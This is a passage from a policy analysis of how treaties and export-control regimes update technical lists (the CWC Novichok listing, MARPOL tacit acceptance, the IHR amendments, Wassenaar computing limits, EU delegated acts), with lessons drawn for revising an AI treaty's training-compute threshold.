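The final text has four new entries. Two contain the families from the joint proposal, with chemicals from Russia's list as further examples. Russia alone proposed the other two, a single chemical and a set of compounds called carbamates. American patents from 1980 and 1981 describe chemical agents of the carbamate type, so the new entries did not implicate only the Soviet programme. After a year and a half of being accused, Russia could also present itself as helping to solve the problem.

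The form of the decisions also made agreement easier. The states failed to agree on a merged amendment, so each side kept its own text. The decision on the joint proposal mentions the poisonings in Salisbury and Amesbury, while the decision on the Russian proposal does not. The word "Novichok" does not appear in either decision or in the schedules, and no party had to accept a finding about who carried out the attack.

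Russia probably moved towards a settlement because it lacked the votes to win. The day after the schedule decision, the Conference passed the OPCW's budget by 106 votes to 19, with 84 needed, over the opposition of Russia, China, Iran and Syria. If states had divided the same way over the joint proposal, Russia would have lost, and its own package could not have passed without Western votes. The Western states also had a reason to avoid a vote. In June 2018 they had outvoted Russia and others to let the OPCW identify the users of chemical weapons, and their opponents were still calling that decision illegitimate in November 2019.

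The bargain also cost little. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Import Control List* (2022) states that the new chemicals have no known industrial uses and that controlling them would cost business nothing. Only two entities in Canada, both part of the government, held licences to possess any Schedule 1 chemical. The Novichok case shows that hostile states can update a technical list together when the update costs them little. A lower compute threshold would restrict some of the most valuable work that companies do, so the case is weak evidence of how states would respond to one.

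Kelle asks whether the change solved the dispute over Russia's compliance or "only temporarily masked" it. "Masked" seems closer to the truth, because listing the agents did not establish whether Russia had kept any.

### Canada's date of 5 February 2021

Under Article XV, the new entries took effect for every party on 7 June 2020. But Canada Treaty Series' *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2023), an official publication, states without explanation that they came into force for Canada on 5 February 2021. The later date matches none of the Canadian orders and bills described below, and may record an internal step or be a mistake. It cannot mean that Canada, which had co-sponsored the change, had a separate international deadline, because Article XV does not provide for one.

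Canada's domestic law, however, lagged behind. The government added the new chemicals to its import control list on 24 June 2022, two years after they entered the Convention's schedules. Export controls had a similar problem. Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2021) says that putting internationally agreed controls into Canadian regulations could take "a number of years", during which a company could legally export the items. To fix this, the order made the list refer to international agreements "as amended from time to time", so that later changes would apply once the government had published an updated guide and 30 days had passed.

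Canada's main statute on chemical weapons contained its own copy of the schedules. The government introduced a bill to delete the copy in March 2020 (Parliament of Canada, *Bill C-9*, 2020), and the Senate passed another in December (Senate of Canada, *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*, 2020). A supporter of a third bill told Parliament that it would make Canadian law "automatically align" with future changes (openparliament.ca, *An Act to amend the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*). Four years after the new entries took effect, the statute still contained the copy and listed no amendment since June 2019 (Justice Canada, *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act*, 1995).

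India avoided the delay because its parliament had already given the government power to update the list. The Ministry of Chemicals and Fertilizers (2020) issued a notification on 12 May 2020 that took effect on 7 June, the same day as the international change. Other states may have further steps, and the US Senate attached conditions on annex changes when it approved the Convention.

A no-objection procedure removes the need for a new ratification but not for national legislation. This would matter a great deal for AI, because a developer follows the law of the country it works in. If that law copied its compute threshold from the treaty, the developer can keep using the old number after the treaty's number has changed.

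### What late listing cost

Novichok agents were already illegal as weapons before they were added to the schedules in June 2020. A state that held a stock of them for use in war had to declare and destroy it even when no schedule listed them, and the attack in Salisbury would have breached the ban at any time since it took effect in 1997.

The delay weakened verification. A government could work on these agents for protective purposes without reporting them as Schedule 1 chemicals, so inspectors were less likely to notice that a supposedly defensive programme was too large. The OPCW's laboratories also lacked the reference data they needed to recognise the agents in samples. Its Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of outside experts, recommended in 2018 that the organisation make such data available.

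Listing led states to disclose some of this work. The OPCW's guidance gave states that already had undeclared facilities working with the new chemicals until 2 October 2020 to declare those facilities. By the end of 2023, states had declared 84 chemicals from the new Schedule 1 entries, according to National Authority CWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* (2024). These declarations do not mean that any state had broken the rules, since small amounts for research are lawful.

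The new entries also proved incomplete. In August 2020, within eleven weeks of their entry into force, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. The OPCW found a nerve agent that combined features of several newly listed chemicals but was not on any schedule, even though the new entries covered thousands of variants. Using the agent was still illegal under the general-purpose criterion, but the Schedule 1 reporting duties did not apply to it.

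### One round of changes in 23 years

The 2019 decisions updated the chemicals annex for the first time "in its history", Director-General Fernando Arias said in a statement quoted in Kimball's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*. The schedules had not changed since 1997.

Most of the delay in adding Novichok agents to the schedules came before any state proposed it. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, published structures for the agents in a 2008 book. The Scientific Advisory Board considered the subject in 2011, but the published accounts contradicted one another and nobody could confirm them independently. States made no proposal until ten years after the book, when an attack had given them both a sample and a political reason to act. The procedure then took 20 months.

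The criterion probably reduced the pressure to act sooner, because an unlisted agent was forbidden anyway. States may also have been reluctant to reopen the lists, since one proposal tends to prompt others. Russia submitted its package six weeks after the Western one, and included a group of chemicals whose listing the OPCW's staff considered unjustified. One round of changes is too little evidence to show which of these reasons mattered more.

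Both proposals met an objection, so adoption by silence, the central feature of the procedure, remains untested for the schedules. No addition to the schedules has yet passed without a decision by the full Conference. The parties have used Article XV for smaller matters, such as a 1999 change that made it easier to ship tiny medical samples of saxitoxin, a shellfish poison.

A compute threshold could not go 23 years, or even ten, without an update. Member states hold a general review of the Convention every five years, but the Convention does not require them to reassess each limit regularly, as the Montreal Protocol does, and only a state can propose a change to the schedules. An AI treaty could combine the Convention's power to add items with a fixed date for review. It could also let an expert panel propose changes, so that updates would not depend on a government's willingness to offend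 another.

### Whether a published list spreads dangerous knowledge

In April 2018 the OPCW confirmed the identity of the Salisbury chemical but put its name and structure in a classified report for governments. By the end of 2019 anyone could read the new families' chemical names and specific examples in the official schedules.

Before 2018, a reader of the open literature could not tell which of several conflicting nerve agent structures were real. The parties' unanimous decision to list the agents largely settled the matter. The parties limited the damage somewhat by writing the entries as broad families, which do not show which member is the most potent. The schedules also contain no instructions for making anything, and producing a nerve agent without killing oneself remains difficult.

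Someone who wants to avoid the reporting duties can also use the list to look for a chemical just outside it. The agent used on Navalny was such a chemical, though there is no public evidence that its makers chose it for that reason, and they may have had it for decades.

Publicly listing the Novichoks was probably worth the risk. Versions of their structures had been in print for a decade, and the governments most able to make the agents had little need of the list to do so. Customs officers and laboratories cannot look for a chemical without knowing what it is. The case for listing a chemical would be weaker if its structure were still secret.

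Publishing a list of restricted AI training methods might reveal dangerous information, though publishing a compute threshold would not. A chemist who reads a formula still has to work out how to make the substance, whereas a developer with enough chips might be able to apply a well-described method directly. Governments could publish only the general category and keep the details in a confidential supplement, much as the OPCW did with its Salisbury report. But companies would then have to obey a rule whose details they were not allowed to read, unless governments disclosed those details to the developers most able to use them.

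## How shipping and health rules bind states that do not opt out

Shipping and health rules use tacit acceptance, under which an adopted change binds each state that does not reject it in time. A state that rejects the change may stay outside it. Under the shipping rules, the change fails for everyone only if enough states object. By contrast, a state that objects under the Chemical Weapons Convention's no-objection procedure can delay a change for everyone but cannot exempt itself. Both procedures treat silence as consent, so a technical update also binds governments that take no interest in it.

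An opt-out makes it easier for governments to accept majority decisions, because they are not bound by changes they reject. But the states that opt out may be the ones it is most important to bind.

### Why the IMO stopped waiting for acceptances

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations body that regulates shipping, turned to tacit acceptance because its older procedure had failed. Amendments to its early treaties usually took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted them. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted amendments to the 1960 Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, six times. None received enough acceptances to enter into force, according to IMO's *Conventions*, a guide to its treaty procedures. An older treaty on oil pollution had the same problem. i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime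 Conventions* lists a 1971 amendment to that treaty, on tanks, as not in force, although a newer treaty has since replaced it.

Governments had already agreed to these amendments at the IMO, so the main obstacle was probably inertia. A ministry has little reason to hurry a new rule on lifeboats through parliament. The two-thirds requirement also became harder to meet as more states joined a treaty, because more of them had to accept each amendment.

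In 1974 governments adopted a new SOLAS convention that contained all six sets of changes and a tacit acceptance rule for most of its annexes. Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months.

### The MARPOL rule

The newer pollution treaty is the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), known as MARPOL. Its annexes cover oil, chemicals, sewage, garbage and air pollution (Annex VI).

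Under Article 16, a party's proposal to change an annex must circulate for at least six months before an IMO committee considers it. Adoption requires two-thirds of the parties present and voting. The committee sets a date, at least ten months ahead, on which the amendment will count as accepted. The amendment is stopped for everyone if objections come before that date from one-third of the parties, or from parties whose merchant fleets together make up half of the world's tonnage. Otherwise it enters into force six months after the acceptance date, at least 16 months after adoption and at least 22 months after the proposal first circulated.

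A state that only wants to exempt itself can declare, before the amendment enters into force, that it does not accept the amendment or that it must expressly approve the amendment before being bound. The second option suits a government whose parliament has not yet voted. Under MARPOL, the state then counts as a non-party for that amendment alone.

Most amendments pass through these steps without trouble. In October 2016 the committee adopted rules for collecting data on ships' fuel consumption. Its resolution, published by IMO, set 1 September 2017 as the acceptance date and 1 March 2018 as the date of entry into force. A slightly earlier change to the criteria for identifying harmful packaged goods drew no blocking objection, according to the University of Oregon's *Amendments To Annex III of the Protocol of 1978*.

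The tonnage test gives power to the states where ships are registered, wherever their owners live. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register a large part of the world fleet for foreign owners, so the test gives these small countries a lot of power. An AI treaty that used computing capacity in the same way would have to decide whether a data centre counts towards the country it is in or its owner's country. In either case, the United States might have a veto by itself, as it would if the treaty copied the Montreal Protocol's 1987 voting rule.

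Tacit acceptance is the default for amendments to MARPOL's annexes, but the committee can decide to require explicit acceptance when it adopts an amendment. The amendment then needs formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, with half of the world's tonnage between them, and it binds only the states that have accepted it. In a treaty with 150 parties, 50 would have to object to stop a change under the tacit rule, while 51 could stop it under the explicit rule by doing nothing. New annexes and changes to MARPOL's articles always need explicit acceptance.

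### The dispute over the Net-Zero Framework

In October 2025 the choice between tacit and explicit acceptance became part of a dispute over climate policy. The IMO's Net-Zero Framework would limit the greenhouse gas emissions per unit of energy in ships' fuel, and the limits would tighten between 2028 and 2035. Ships that exceeded them would pay into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. IMO (2025) describes the framework as a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, so the tacit acceptance rule would ordinarily apply.

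The committee approved the draft by vote in April 2025. BIMCO, a shipping industry association, reports in *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) that the United States did not attend. Approval allowed the text to circulate before a special session in October, where the parties were to adopt it. By then President Trump had threatened sanctions against countries that voted in favour, according to The Straits Times' *Moment of truth for maritime industry at London meet*.

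Riviera, a trade publication, reports that the United States and Saudi Arabia proposed explicit acceptance at the October session. BIMCO explains that this mattered because the framework contained fixed dates, including a first monitoring year that began on 1 January 2028. Under tacit acceptance, the framework could have been in force by then. Explicit acceptance has no deadline, so some duties might have fallen due before the framework became law, and it might never have become law. States that did not want to oppose a climate measure openly could have stopped it by not sending in an acceptance.

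The committee came close to voting on the acceptance procedure, but Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year before it could. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions, according to Ship Technology. China and India voted to postpone, according to CIMAC, an engine industry association, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea abstained after supporting the framework in April. Postponing the framework was much easier than adopting it, because the motion passed with 54 per cent of the votes for and against, while adoption would have required two-thirds.

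Support recovered somewhat at the committee's next session, which ended on 1 May 2026. Schandert (2026), in *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain*, counts 55 countries that spoke for the framework and 51 that wanted to reopen or weaken it. If they had voted as they spoke, the framework would have had 52 per cent of the vote, still far short of two-thirds.

The same session adopted stricter limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic. They will enter into force on 1 September 2027, 16 months after adoption, according to IMO's *Marine Environment Protection Committee “back on track” towards consensus* (2026). These limits also belong to Annex VI, and BIMCO considered them uncontroversial. But in October 2025 they were in the same package as the framework, so the adjournment delayed them by half a year. An AI treaty should let the parties vote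 on routine corrections separately from changes that some of them will oppose.

The parties had planned to return to the framework on 4 December 2026. Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that the committee instead extended its regular meeting to cover that day, and the special session stayed adjourned. By then, several delegations were arguing that compulsory payments fall outside Annex VI. Article 16 gives their argument some support, because it requires an amendment to relate to the substance of the annex it changes. The IMO's lawyers had advised that MARPOL could include the payments if its parties chose to.

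On 4 December, member states deferred adoption for the second time, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026). They did approve a compromise text as a basis for further talks. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) reports that the text starts with one set of targets instead of two, leaves the figures undecided, and lets companies invest in cleaner shipping projects instead of paying into the fund. According to Arab News' *UN maritime agency delays adopting plan to decarbonize ships*, the parties would have to approve any replacement in April 2027 before they could adopt it in October. With 16 months for tacit acceptance, it could then take effect in February 2029, nearly four years after the parties approved the original.

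Tacit acceptance was designed to stop government inaction from delaying a change, and it does this well. It is much less effective against governments determined to prevent a change, because they can fight it before adoption. A lower compute threshold would cost powerful companies money, so it would probably meet determined opposition.

### The 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations

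The International Health Regulations set out what states must do about outbreaks and other health risks that may cross borders. The World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) meet, can amend them without ratification. States have a fixed period to reject an amendment or make a reservation that excludes part of it. An amendment still takes effect for the states that do not reject it, however many others do.

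The Assembly adopted amendments on 1 June 2024, after the COVID-19 pandemic. WHO's Director-General formally notified states on 19 September 2024, giving them ten months, until 19 July 2025, to reject the amendments or make reservations. The British government reviewed the amendments across departments during that time and accepted all of them, according to a statement to the UK Parliament. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. WHO's *Amended International Health Regulations enter into force* (2025) puts the number of parties to the Regulations at 196, two more than WHO has members.

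The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline. Otherwise, the amendments would have bound it even though it was withdrawing from WHO. In a joint statement published by the US Department of Health and Human Services, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. and Secretary of State Marco Rubio objected that the amendments expanded WHO's role in emergencies and used vague terms. They also objected that the public had too little input, that the amendments required the adoption of digital health documents, and that WHO was open to political influence, especially from China. They presented the rejection as a defence of national sovereignty.

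HHS's *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), a press release from the same day, went further and claimed that WHO would gain the power to order global lockdowns. That claim was false, and FactCheck.org's *RFK Jr., HHS Wrong About WHO Power Under Updated Global Health Regulations* (2025) reports that experts called it "entirely untrue". The error made no legal difference to the U.S. rejection, because a state does not have to justify rejecting amendments.

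A few other countries also rejected the amendments, according to the South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries. For the great majority of countries, the amendments took effect less than 16 months after adoption. The Pandemic Agreement, which WHO's members adopted as a treaty, still needs ratifications before it can enter into force.

The long objection period also had a political effect. The Assembly adopted the amendments while Joe Biden was president, and his successor rejected them. Ten months gives a parliament time to examine a change, but also makes it more likely that an election will fall between a government's vote and its final answer. A shorter period would suit a compute threshold better in both respects, although legislatures would have less time for hearings.

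The three procedures compare as follows.

| | MARPOL annex, tacit acceptance | MARPOL annex, explicit acceptance | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of silence | The change binds the state | The change does not bind the state | The change binds the state |
| What stops an adopted change for everyone | Objections from one-third of parties, or from parties with half of world tonnage | Too few acceptances | Nothing |
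| Time to entry into force | At least 16 months from adoption | No fixed limit | 12 months from notice for the 2024 amendments |

### If one leading AI state rejects a lower threshold

No opt-out from an AI treaty has yet been tested, so the effects must be inferred from the shipping and health rules. Suppose an AI treaty limits training runs to 10^25 FLOP and its parties vote to lower the limit to 10^24. China, Britain and most others accept or stay silent, and the United States rejects the change. A run of 5 × 10^24 FLOP is now unlawful in China but lawful in the United States. The default rule on amendments would give the same result between the United States and the other parties. Tacit acceptance still binds dozens of states that might never have formally accepted the lower limit, but many of them may have no developer capable of such a run.

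An opt-out does less harm when a state's compliance is useful even if others don't comply. If a twentieth of the world's ships stay outside a rule on sulphur, the other ships still emit less of it, and people in the ports they visit breathe cleaner air. A country that improves its laboratories under the Health Regulations will detect outbreaks sooner whatever the United States does, although an outbreak that one government fails to report can still reach all the others. Some parts of an AI annex would work similarly. For example, a state that requires better capability tests learns more about its own developers' models, even if a rival keeps the old tests.

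A limit on dangerous training is more vulnerable to opt-outs. Suppose large training runs create a 5 per cent risk each year of an accident that harms every country, the risk is spread evenly over five states, and the lower limit would remove it wherever it applied. If one state opts out, the risk falls to 1 per cent, so the others' compliance is still well worth having. If that state accounts for four-fifths of the risk because most large runs take place there, the total falls only to 4 per cent. It may hardly fall at all if developers elsewhere respond by renting data centres there. The accepting states could forbid their own companies to do that, but they could not stop that state's companies from hiring the same researchers.

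These figures leave out the effect on rivals, which may be worse. China might accept a lower limit on the assumption that the United States would too. If the United States then rejected it one day before the deadline, as it did with the health amendments, China would have one day to decide whether to remain bound while its main competitor was not. China would probably prefer to reject early, and the United States might do the same for the same reason. Both could then end up outside a limit that each would have accepted if the other had.

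Drafters could reduce this danger by giving the other parties more time, perhaps 60 days, to reconsider after a leading AI state opts out, or by letting the change take effect only if no leading AI state had rejected it. The second option would protect each leading state from being the only one restrained, but it would also give each a veto, and the treaty would lose much of the intended benefit of tacit acceptance. The extra period seems better because states that want the lower limit regardless of what others do could still keep it. The treaty could also require a state that opts out to report any run between the old limit and the new one, so that the others at least know what they are exposed to.

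Article 5 of MARPOL also requires parties to apply its rules to the ships of non-parties as far as necessary to ensure that these ships receive "no more favourable treatment". A state that rejects an annex amendment counts as a non-party for that amendment, so its ships may still have to follow the new rule when they enter the ports of states that accepted it. An opt-out is therefore of little use to a shipping company that trades worldwide.

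An AI treaty could copy this by requiring its parties to bar the sale and use of any model trained above the compute limit, wherever it was trained. A company that earns much of its revenue abroad would then have a reason to respect the limit even if its own government had rejected it. But the limit would be harder to check than a ship's fuel, which an inspector can test on board. Nobody can reliably tell from a finished model how much compute was used to train it, so the accepting states would need records from data centres in the outside state. The ban would not cover models that the outside state used only at home or in its armed forces. Nor would it prevent an accident during training, which could harm even countries that had banned the model.

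The port rule may also help explain why the United States treated the two cases differently. In health, it could opt out completely by sending a letter, so it had little need to stop other states. In shipping, an opt-out would not have shielded American trade from the framework's charges, because most of that trade travels on foreign ships. The United States therefore had a strong reason to prevent adoption. If an AI treaty closed foreign markets to models trained above a new limit, the leading AI states would have a similar reason to fight the limit before adoption. Under a two-thirds rule like MARPOL's, they would need just over a third of the votes to defeat it.

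## How the Wassenaar Arrangement updates voluntary lists by consensus

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that keep common lists of weapons and sensitive technologies, which companies may export only with a licence. The states revise the lists every year. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each state applies the changes through its own export law, so the revisions never need ratification. Because they require consensus, any member can keep a change off the common lists, whereas under the shipping rules a government that dislikes a change can stay outside it. Russia has reportedly blocked several proposals since it invaded Ukraine in 2022.

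The lists include a limit on computing performance, which the participants have raised at least five times since 2005. The limit applies to the speed of a machine, not the total operations in a training run, but it is probably the closest precedent for an AI compute threshold.

### Commitments without a treaty

The arrangement began work in 1996 as the successor to COCOM, a committee through which 17 states, most of them NATO members, had restricted exports to communist countries. Every EU state except Cyprus takes part, as do the United States, Russia, India and Japan, but China and Israel do not. *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a profile by the American non-profit NTI, describes it as a voluntary association with no formal means of enforcing compliance.

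One list covers munitions and the other covers dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. An exporter of a listed item must ask its government for a licence, and the government decides on its own whether to grant it. Participants report refusals to one another, but one may approve a sale that another has refused, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2023). COCOM had a rule against such undercutting.

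### One proposal, from review to export rule

The current computer limit started as an American proposal. In 2004 the US Departments of Defense and Energy reviewed which computers mattered most for national security and how to measure them. The United States proposed a new formula and limit at a Wassenaar meeting in April 2005. Specialists from the participating states examine such proposals during the year in the Experts Group, which handles questions about the lists. The plenary, where all the states sit, normally meets in December and adopts only proposals that have reached consensus. It adopted this one in December 2005.

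Each government then had to change its own rules. In the United States, a 1997 statute requires the president to wait 60 days after reporting to Congress before relaxing the limit for certain countries. President George W. Bush sent the report on 3 February 2006, and the limit took effect on 24 April, a year after the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that licenses dual-use exports, gives the dates in its rule *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006).

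No parliament had to ratify anything, because the participants had promised only to apply the lists under their existing domestic powers. The US agency can issue such rules without public comment because American law exempts military and foreign affairs from that requirement.

Participants promise to apply changes "as soon as possible", but they have no deadline. The United States has taken from four to 19 months to apply changes to the computer limit. The EU applied the plenary decisions of December 2025 on 20 November 2026, almost a year later. In the meantime, a company in one country may need a licence for a product that a competitor elsewhere can export without one. *Export Controls for High Performance Computers* (2011), a US rule published in the Federal Register, came into force a year and a half after the plenary decision it applied. In it, the US government warned that uneven adoption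 disrupts trade and causes tension between participants.

### A computing limit that kept rising

The formula adopted in 2005 calculates a computer's adjusted peak performance. It multiplies the peak rate at which the processors can perform calculations on 64-bit numbers, in trillions per second, by 0.9 for vector processors, which the most specialised supercomputers used, or by 0.3 for others. A cluster of non-vector processors with a peak of 2.5 trillion operations per second scores 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT), exactly the 2005 limit. A vector machine reaches the same score at about 0.83 trillion.

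| Plenary | Old limit (WT) | New limit (WT) | In force in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2005 | Different measure | 0.75 | 24 April 2006 |
| December 2009 | 0.75 | 1.5 | 24 June 2011 |
| December 2011 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2 July 2012 |
| December 2013 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 30 August 2014 |
| December 2021 | 29 | 70 | 14 March 2023 |

The December 2015 plenary also raised the limit, according to the Federal Register's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016). By 2021 the limit was 29 WT.

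The participants mostly raised the limit when ordinary commercial machines were about to cross it. The 2011 increase came after two leading manufacturers announced processors with eight cores, or calculating units, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2011 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2012). The bureau's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2014) gives much the same reason for the next increase. By 2021, large servers, which banks and hospitals wanted for their databases, were approaching the limit of 29 WT and would probably exceed it with the processors due in 2022. The participants expected the new limit of 70 WT to leave enough room for a few years, according to the bureau's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023).

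From 2005 to 2021 the limit rose 93-fold, doubling about every 29 months. Whether it kept pace with hardware depends on the period. The US agency expected the 2021 increase to leave the number of licence applications unchanged because it only matched the growth in performance. This is some evidence that the limit kept pace, although it comes from the regulator. The limit did less well in the first years, when American exporters worked under the 0.75 WT limit from April 2006 to June 2011 while the industry moved from two-core to eight-core processors. Yearly meetings allow yearly revisions but do not guarantee them. The 2020 meetings were cancelled because of the pandemic, so the 2019 lists stayed in force.

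Every increase in the threshold loosened the control. Consensus comes fairly easily when every participant's exporters gain, and a late increase mainly means extra paperwork and some lost sales for them. An AI threshold would need to come down as algorithms improved, so the parties would have to agree to restrict their own developers further, and any delay would leave dangerous training runs uncontrolled. The Wassenaar series shows that states can keep a computing threshold current when they only have to relax it, but it contains no example of them lowering one.

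The participants also had to replace the unit of measurement, which until 2005 was millions of theoretical operations per second. The US limit in that unit was 260 until 1998, and a later rule reproduced by vLex raised it from 28,000 to 190,000. The old formula counted calculations on short numbers, which cheap processors could by then do in bulk for video and sound. It could overstate a machine's scientific capability by a factor of two, and it ranked clusters of cheap processors alongside specialised supercomputers that mattered much more to the military. People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999.

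The formula that replaced it does not count calculations on short numbers. This suited the scientific simulations that worried governments in 2005, but AI developers do most of their training with numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so a chip's score is a poor guide to its value for AI. The drafters of an AI annex should therefore make the counting rule as easy to revise as the threshold. Otherwise, the parties could update the threshold on schedule for years while still measuring the wrong thing.

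### The mistake in the intrusion software entry

In December 2013 the plenary added controls on surveillance technology, including tools for hacking into computers and phones. The controls were meant to restrain companies that sold such tools to repressive governments. The drafters defined "intrusion software" as software that evades a device's protections to extract data or change how a program runs. They listed the systems for creating and delivering this software and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself.

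The last item caused the trouble because researchers who find a flaw in a program often send the manufacturer a working demonstration of how to exploit it, and the explanation could count as technology for developing intrusion software. Read literally, the entry could have required a researcher to get an export licence before warning a foreign company that its product was unsafe.

The US agency left the cybersecurity entries out of its 2014 rule and published a proposal for them in May 2015. Security companies and researchers objected strongly. According to NTI, the US government accepted in March 2016 that the entry needed renegotiation. In December 2017 the plenary exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. The United States applied the corrected controls in early 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

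The people who would have had to comply with the entry spotted the problem quickly, but only after 41 states had adopted the text. The correction then needed the same consensus as the original. The lists' voluntary status helped, because the United States could decline to apply the faulty wording while it negotiated. A party to the Chemical Weapons Convention could not do this once the period for objections had passed. An AI annex that listed dangerous training methods could easily repeat the mistake, since researchers who test whether a model can deceive people may use the same methods as someone trying to build a deceptive one. Publishing the draft entry for comment before adoption would be an easy precaution.

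### What it costs to give everyone a veto

Since 2022 the participants have failed to agree on several additions to the lists. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Dual-use and arms trade controls* attributes this to a Russian veto. A European Commission white paper of January 2024 refers only to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies. Outsiders cannot easily check these accounts, since neither the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2024 Outcomes* (2024) nor its *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) mentions a blocked proposal.

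The same statements show that the arrangement still works for less contentious items. In 2024 the participants added sub-orbital spacecraft and a technology for making metal powders used in 3D printing. In 2025 they revised the entries on lasers and cameras and removed some underwater lighting that no longer had military significance. Their next plenary, chaired by South Korea, was due in Vienna in December 2026, and no outcome appears to have been public by 4 December.

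Consensus becomes harder to reach as the number of states grows. If each of 42 states has a 1 per cent chance of objecting to a proposal, independently of the others, the proposal passes about 66 per cent of the time. If the chance is 2 per cent, it passes 43 per cent of the time. In a treaty with 150 parties, even a 1 per cent chance would let only 22 per cent of proposals pass. With the same chances of objection, a two-thirds rule would pass nearly all of them. These figures are only illustrative, because real objections are not independent and governments withdraw proposals or bargain over them.

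Some participants also have more to lose from using a veto than others. A state that normally gains from the common lists has reason to use its veto sparingly, because others can block its own proposals the following year. Russia has much less to lose. With some exceptions, the EU bans the sale to Russia of everything on its dual-use list, so a new Wassenaar entry that reaches the EU list also cuts off a source of supply for Russian buyers. Russia also has little goodwill left to lose by blocking the entry. If it does, the other participants lose a common standard that would stop their exporters from undercutting one another.

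### How the EU and others went round the veto

The European Commission found a way to list the blocked items without Russia. It normally updates the EU list once a year to match what member states have accepted in the export-control regimes. It does this by a delegated act, a measure that changes non-essential parts of a law. In its white paper, the Commission proposed that member states commit to the blocked controls so that it could add them too, and they did so on 23 May 2025. The September 2025 update created a separate "500 series" of EU-only entries, including quantum computers and very powerful chips.

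Member states accepted a second group of commitments on 15 April 2026. The resulting list took effect on 20 November, according to National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). This route took seven months from commitment to law, less time than the plenary decisions of December 2025 took to reach the same list.

The additions include equipment for making advanced chips and a second performance limit for the chips themselves. The 2025 limit covers any chip with a total processing performance of at least 6,000. The second limit adds data-centre chips that score from 1,600 up to 6,000 and deliver at least 5.92 points per square millimetre of the relevant circuitry. A data-centre chip that scores 2,000 on 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7 and needs a licence. If the same performance takes 400 square millimetres, the density is 5 and the second limit does not apply. The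 second limit makes it harder to avoid the first by selling more, smaller chips that are equally advanced.

The EU can also correct these entries without asking the other Wassenaar participants. It narrowed its controls on quantum computing technology in 2026, a year after introducing them, whereas the Wassenaar participants took four years to correct the intrusion software entry.

SIPRI reports that a growing number of states have adopted controls that participants discussed at Wassenaar but could not agree on. Norway generally copies the EU list into its own regulations and will probably do so again, according to Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026). South Korea added advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to its list on 1 September 2026. Law firm Yulchon's guide, *Korea's Revised Export Control Of Strategic Items* (2026), describes these additions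 as updates adopted by the international regimes, although the EU treats its own new controls on such items as additional to the regimes' decisions.

### Whether parallel lists rescue the regime or replace it

Governments have so far used parallel lists to adopt many of the controls that Russia blocked, and for the newest technologies these lists have begun to replace the regime. The participants still do much of the technical work together at Wassenaar, and SIPRI found no significant effort to dismantle the existing instruments. But smaller groups of governments that already agree now make the decisions on advanced chips. India, Turkey, Mexico and South Africa participate in Wassenaar but have no duty to follow an entry that appears only on the EU list. If enough important items move to the parallel lists, governments will have less reason to bargain over the common list, which could be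 left with lasers, parachutes and other subjects on which Russia does not disagree with the other participants.

This may be acceptable for export controls. A small group of states can effectively restrict a technology if they make nearly all of it, and a Russian veto at Wassenaar does not oblige any European company to sell to Russia.

A limit on AI training would be much harder to rescue this way. If the United States vetoed a lower threshold and other governments adopted it at home, the outcome would be much the same as after an American opt-out under tacit acceptance. The others could retaliate by withholding chipmaking equipment, which American companies also depend on, but few governments would start an economic confrontation with the United States over a revision to a technical annex.

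## How EU delegated acts update lists and the AI Act threshold

The European Commission added quantum computers and powerful chips to the EU's export-control list without waiting for the Wassenaar participants, using a power that EU lawmakers had given it in advance. The EU's AI Act gives the Commission a similar power to change a training-compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could have used this power at any time since the Act entered into force in August 2024. It appears not to have changed the threshold, although experts and some member states have asked for a new one.

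### What lawmakers can hand to the Commission

The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers from the 27 member states sit, make most EU law together. Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union allows them to pass a law that lets the Commission, the EU's executive, supplement or amend the law's "non-essential elements" by delegated act. The law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of this power. It may also allow Parliament or the Council to revoke the power, or to stop a particular act by objecting within a set period.

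To object to a delegated act, Parliament needs a majority of all its members, which is 361 of 720 whatever the turnout. The Council needs a qualified majority, which depends on both the number of states and their population, so France and Germany could not block an act there by themselves. A single government has far more power to delay or block a change under the Chemical Weapons Convention or at Wassenaar.

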